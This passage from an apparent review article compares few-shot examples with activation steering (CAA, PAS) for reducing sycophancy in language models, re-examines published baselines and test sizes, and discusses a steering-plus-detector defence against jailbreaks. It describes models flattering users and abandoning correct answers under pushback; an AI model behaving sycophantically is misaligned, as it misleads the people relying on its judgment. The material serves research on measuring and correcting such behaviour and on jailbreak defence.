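| Feedback, Llama | 82.5 | 86.8 | 72.8 | 80.7 | 62.3 |
| Math, Gemma | 57.1 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
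| Math, Qwen | 29.0 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 27.4 | 14.5 |
| Math, Llama | 40.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Average | 55.5 | 50.2 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 37.1 |

Whether examples seem to reduce sycophancy can depend on the baseline. On NLPClaim, Qwen's sycophancy rate with three corrections was 58.5%, which is higher than the 45.1% for the few-shot prompt without examples but lower than the 74.4% for the unsteered model in the CAA results. The direction of the effect also depends on the baseline for Llama, and for both models with eight corrections.

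The published averages do not use one baseline consistently. Using the no-examples column as the baseline reproduces the published increase of 5.0 points, but gives a reduction of 18.4 points rather than the published 13.4. Using the unsteered column gives a reduction of 23.9 points and an increase of 5.6. Examples may therefore have reduced sycophancy considerably more than CAA did, but nobody can tell from these data without knowing why the two baselines differ.

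The percentages are also consistent with small test sets, from about 44 questions for Llama on Math to about 116 for Gemma on Feedback. At those sizes, one answer can change a rate by up to 2.3 points.

### Choosing the best setting afterwards

Taking each method's largest shift overstates how well they would all work in practice, because a developer has to choose a setting before seeing the results. It also favours methods with more settings. CAA had twelve nonzero multipliers, PAS had five strengths, and few-shot prompting had four sets of examples.

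Using one setting for all nine combinations gives weaker and less regular results. Compared with the prompt without examples, three examples of corrections reduced sycophancy by 8.1 points on average, and eight reduced it by 3.9. Eight examples of honest agreement reduced it by 13.1 points, but more than half of that came from Qwen on Feedback, where the baseline is most doubtful. CAA's strongest negative multiplier reduced sycophancy by 10.2 points. Its strongest positive multiplier, which should have increased sycophancy, reduced it by 4.2.

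The published CAA averages use the largest shift in each direction regardless of the multiplier's sign, so they include some shifts opposite to the intended direction. Counting only shifts in the intended direction lowers the average reduction from 13.2 to 11.8 points and the average increase from 11.4 to 10.4. For Qwen on Feedback, all six multipliers meant to reduce sycophancy raised it, from 43.1% to between 50.0% and 60.3%.

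Some of the large shifts probably occur because the model has stopped answering properly. The strongest positive multiplier cut Gemma's honesty rate on Feedback from 75.0% to 0.9%, but its sycophancy rate was only 45.0%, so more than half of its answers matched neither option. At the strongest negative multiplier, Gemma's published honesty and sycophancy rates on Feedback add up to 103.4%, which is impossible because each answer belongs to only one category.

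Chen, Feng and colleagues also applied CAA differently from Panickssery and colleagues' original method. They added the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, rather than only at tokens after the prompt. They describe a search over layers for PAS but not for CAA.

PAS gave more predictable results than either alternative, but it depended heavily on its settings. Its correlation fell from +0.92 to +0.18 at a different layer, and to +0.32 with exponents of 1.5 and 1 instead of 2 and 1. The researchers compared these versions on the same three datasets as the main results, so the chosen exponents may fit those datasets unusually well. They chose the layer and the number of directions using a separate test on the training pairs.

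PAS also worked without adjustment in two further tests, on free-text replies about moral conflicts and survey opinions, where the average correlation was +0.94. However, each model answered only 30 prompts per test. In all these tests, the model should resist the user's suggestion or self-assessment, or judge it independently, so they do not show whether PAS makes a model reject users who are right.

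The correlation of +0.46 for examples is hard to interpret. The few-shot prompts differed in kind as well as number, and both kinds showed honest behaviour, so they do not form a scale from less to more honest.

### Prompting and steering in other tests

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, *AxBench*, which tested many ways to steer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards chosen concepts. Prompting outperformed every existing steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, were not competitive.

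Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the last result. They found that sparse autoencoders come close to AxBench's fine-tuning method when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Prompting had scored higher than fine-tuning, so this narrows the gap but does not change the ranking. AxBench also tests bringing a concept into a text, which is a different task from resisting a mistaken user, and it does not measure the effect of example refusals or corrections.

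Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, reached the opposite conclusion for sycophancy. In their test, a model chooses between a well-reasoned reply and one that flatters or reassures the user. For each of twelve models, they wrote an instruction targeting the model's most common kind of mistake and tested it on 75 items. The share of well-reasoned choices fell from 93.3% to 61.3% for Gemma 2 27B and from 88.0% to 78.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 96.0% to 97.3% for Mixtral 8×7B and did not change for GPT-4o.

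They then tried steering on a model outside the twelve, Qwen2.5-7B, and reported an increase from 66.7% to 75.8% on 45 items. Judging by the breakdown of errors, correct choices rose from 30 to 34. Even if steering turned no correct answer wrong, a gain of four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125 in a sign test). Among the errors, choices of cautiously worded replies that avoid open disagreement rose from four to seven, while choices of emotionally reassuring replies fell from seven to two.

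Pandey and colleagues conclude that prompts are brittle and that steering can change the underlying bias. Their results support the first claim for the instructions they tested. The results provide little evidence about which method is better, since no model received both, and they do not cover few-shot prompts.

### A direction that failed its test

Steering can also fail because the contrast pairs do not produce a reliable direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that separates giving way under pushback from holding firm. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in four ways and recorded the activations just before the second reply. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama did so in 43.1%.

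The experimenters used AUROC to measure how well a direction separated cases where the model gave way from cases where it held firm. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving way scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.53 on questions the experimenters had not used to calculate it. Its AUROC was 0.81 when they tested it on the same cases they had used to calculate it.

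With more data, the best AUROC on held-out questions was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum for a usable direction that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. The same procedure perfectly separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it, so it could detect a direction when a clear one existed.

Since neither model passed, the experimenters never ran the steering. This direction predicted the models' behaviour poorly, but adding it might still have had an effect. Larger models may also have a clearer direction. Even so, the pilot is a useful warning about contrast sets of a few dozen cases, because a model with far more activations than cases can almost always separate the cases it has already seen.

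Other studies also disagree about sycophancy directions. Aamir and Bin Adil report that several groups have changed sycophantic behaviour with average-difference vectors, but Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in the residual stream and steer it effectively only through a small set of attention heads. Shapira and colleagues and Chen, Ying and colleagues had also found that agreement depends on particular weights and heads.

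In the pushback results, a plain "Are you sure?" was the most effective challenge for Qwen, which gave way 49.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% after an emotional appeal. Llama gave way less often after "Are you sure?" (37.8%) than after an emotional appeal (52.4%). Few-shot examples or contrast pairs that show only one kind of pressure may therefore miss the kind that affects a particular model most.

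### Refusal lacks a direct comparison

No published experiment appears to give figures for both few-shot examples and activation steering on the same refusal test. The closest is the CAA paper's table, which compares steering with system prompts. The paper also describes few-shot prompts as less effective, including for refusal, but gives no results for them.

Steering can defend against jailbreaks. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, combined it with a detector that checks each prompt for harm. If the detector flags the prompt, the software adds a refusal direction throughout the model's reply. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention heads, this lowered the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0%. For an attack adapted to the defence, the rate fell from 15.0% to 1.0%, and the detector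 flagged all 100 prompts.

However, simply returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a prompt worked equally well. The protection therefore came from the detector, and steering added none. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge this and present the experiment as evidence that the direction controls refusal rather than as a better defence.

They also found that the direction that best detected harm did not control refusal, whereas the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts did. So a direction that predicts well can still steer poorly. If the reverse is also possible, Aamir and Bin Adil's direction might have been able to steer the models despite its weak predictions in their test.

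These success rates cannot be compared with those Wei, Wang and colleagues measured for example refusals, because the models, attacks and scoring all differ, and example refusals worked without a detector. A fair test would use one model and one detector, and apply either the steering vector or a few example refusals to each flagged prompt. It would also run both methods without the detector, and measure how often the model refuses harmless requests each time.

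### Costs and side effects

Examples take little work to prepare but add text to every request. If eight examples with reasoning take 150 tokens each, they add 1,200 tokens to every conversation, or 1.2 billion over a million conversations. Services that store and reuse the processed start of a prompt can reduce the added computation. Steering adds no tokens, and adding one vector at one layer takes very little computation.

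Steering takes little preparation if the developer already has the model's weights and suitable questions. Panickssery and colleagues computed each vector in about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the search over layers and directions for PAS took less than an hour per model. Most of the effort goes into the contrast pairs and tuning. In the PAS study, CAA multipliers went up to 180 for Gemma and Qwen but only to 20 for Llama, because the models' activations differ in size. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that settings copied from one model to another failed.

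A new version of a model may not always need a new steering vector. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. Examples are easier to transfer between models because any chat model can take them in its prompt, but their effect has to be measured again for each model. Compared with the prompt without examples, three corrections cut Gemma's sycophancy on NLPClaim by 30.5 points but raised Qwen's by 13.4.

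Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58, and adding the refusal vector lowered it to 0.59. Panickssery and colleagues describe the overall effect on MMLU as not significant, but a safety-minded developer would steer in these two directions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62. Larger multipliers made the model's free text noticeably worse.

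Shapira et al. and Ma et al. found that steering against sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept good evidence. The choice of vector may affect how serious this side effect is. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's review, Kelkar et al. used vectors for a doubting or scrutinising persona instead of a sycophancy vector. These achieved 68–98% of CAA's reduction in sycophancy and kept the model accurate when the user was right.

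A badly chosen set of examples can teach the model a pattern such as always refusing, but the developer can read the examples and may notice the problem in advance. A steering vector is a list of numbers whose meaning is hard to check, and too strong a multiplier can reverse the intended effect or stop the model from answering properly. However, a developer can adjust the multiplier in small steps or set it to zero for requests that do not need steering, whereas the smallest change to a few-shot prompt is often a whole example.
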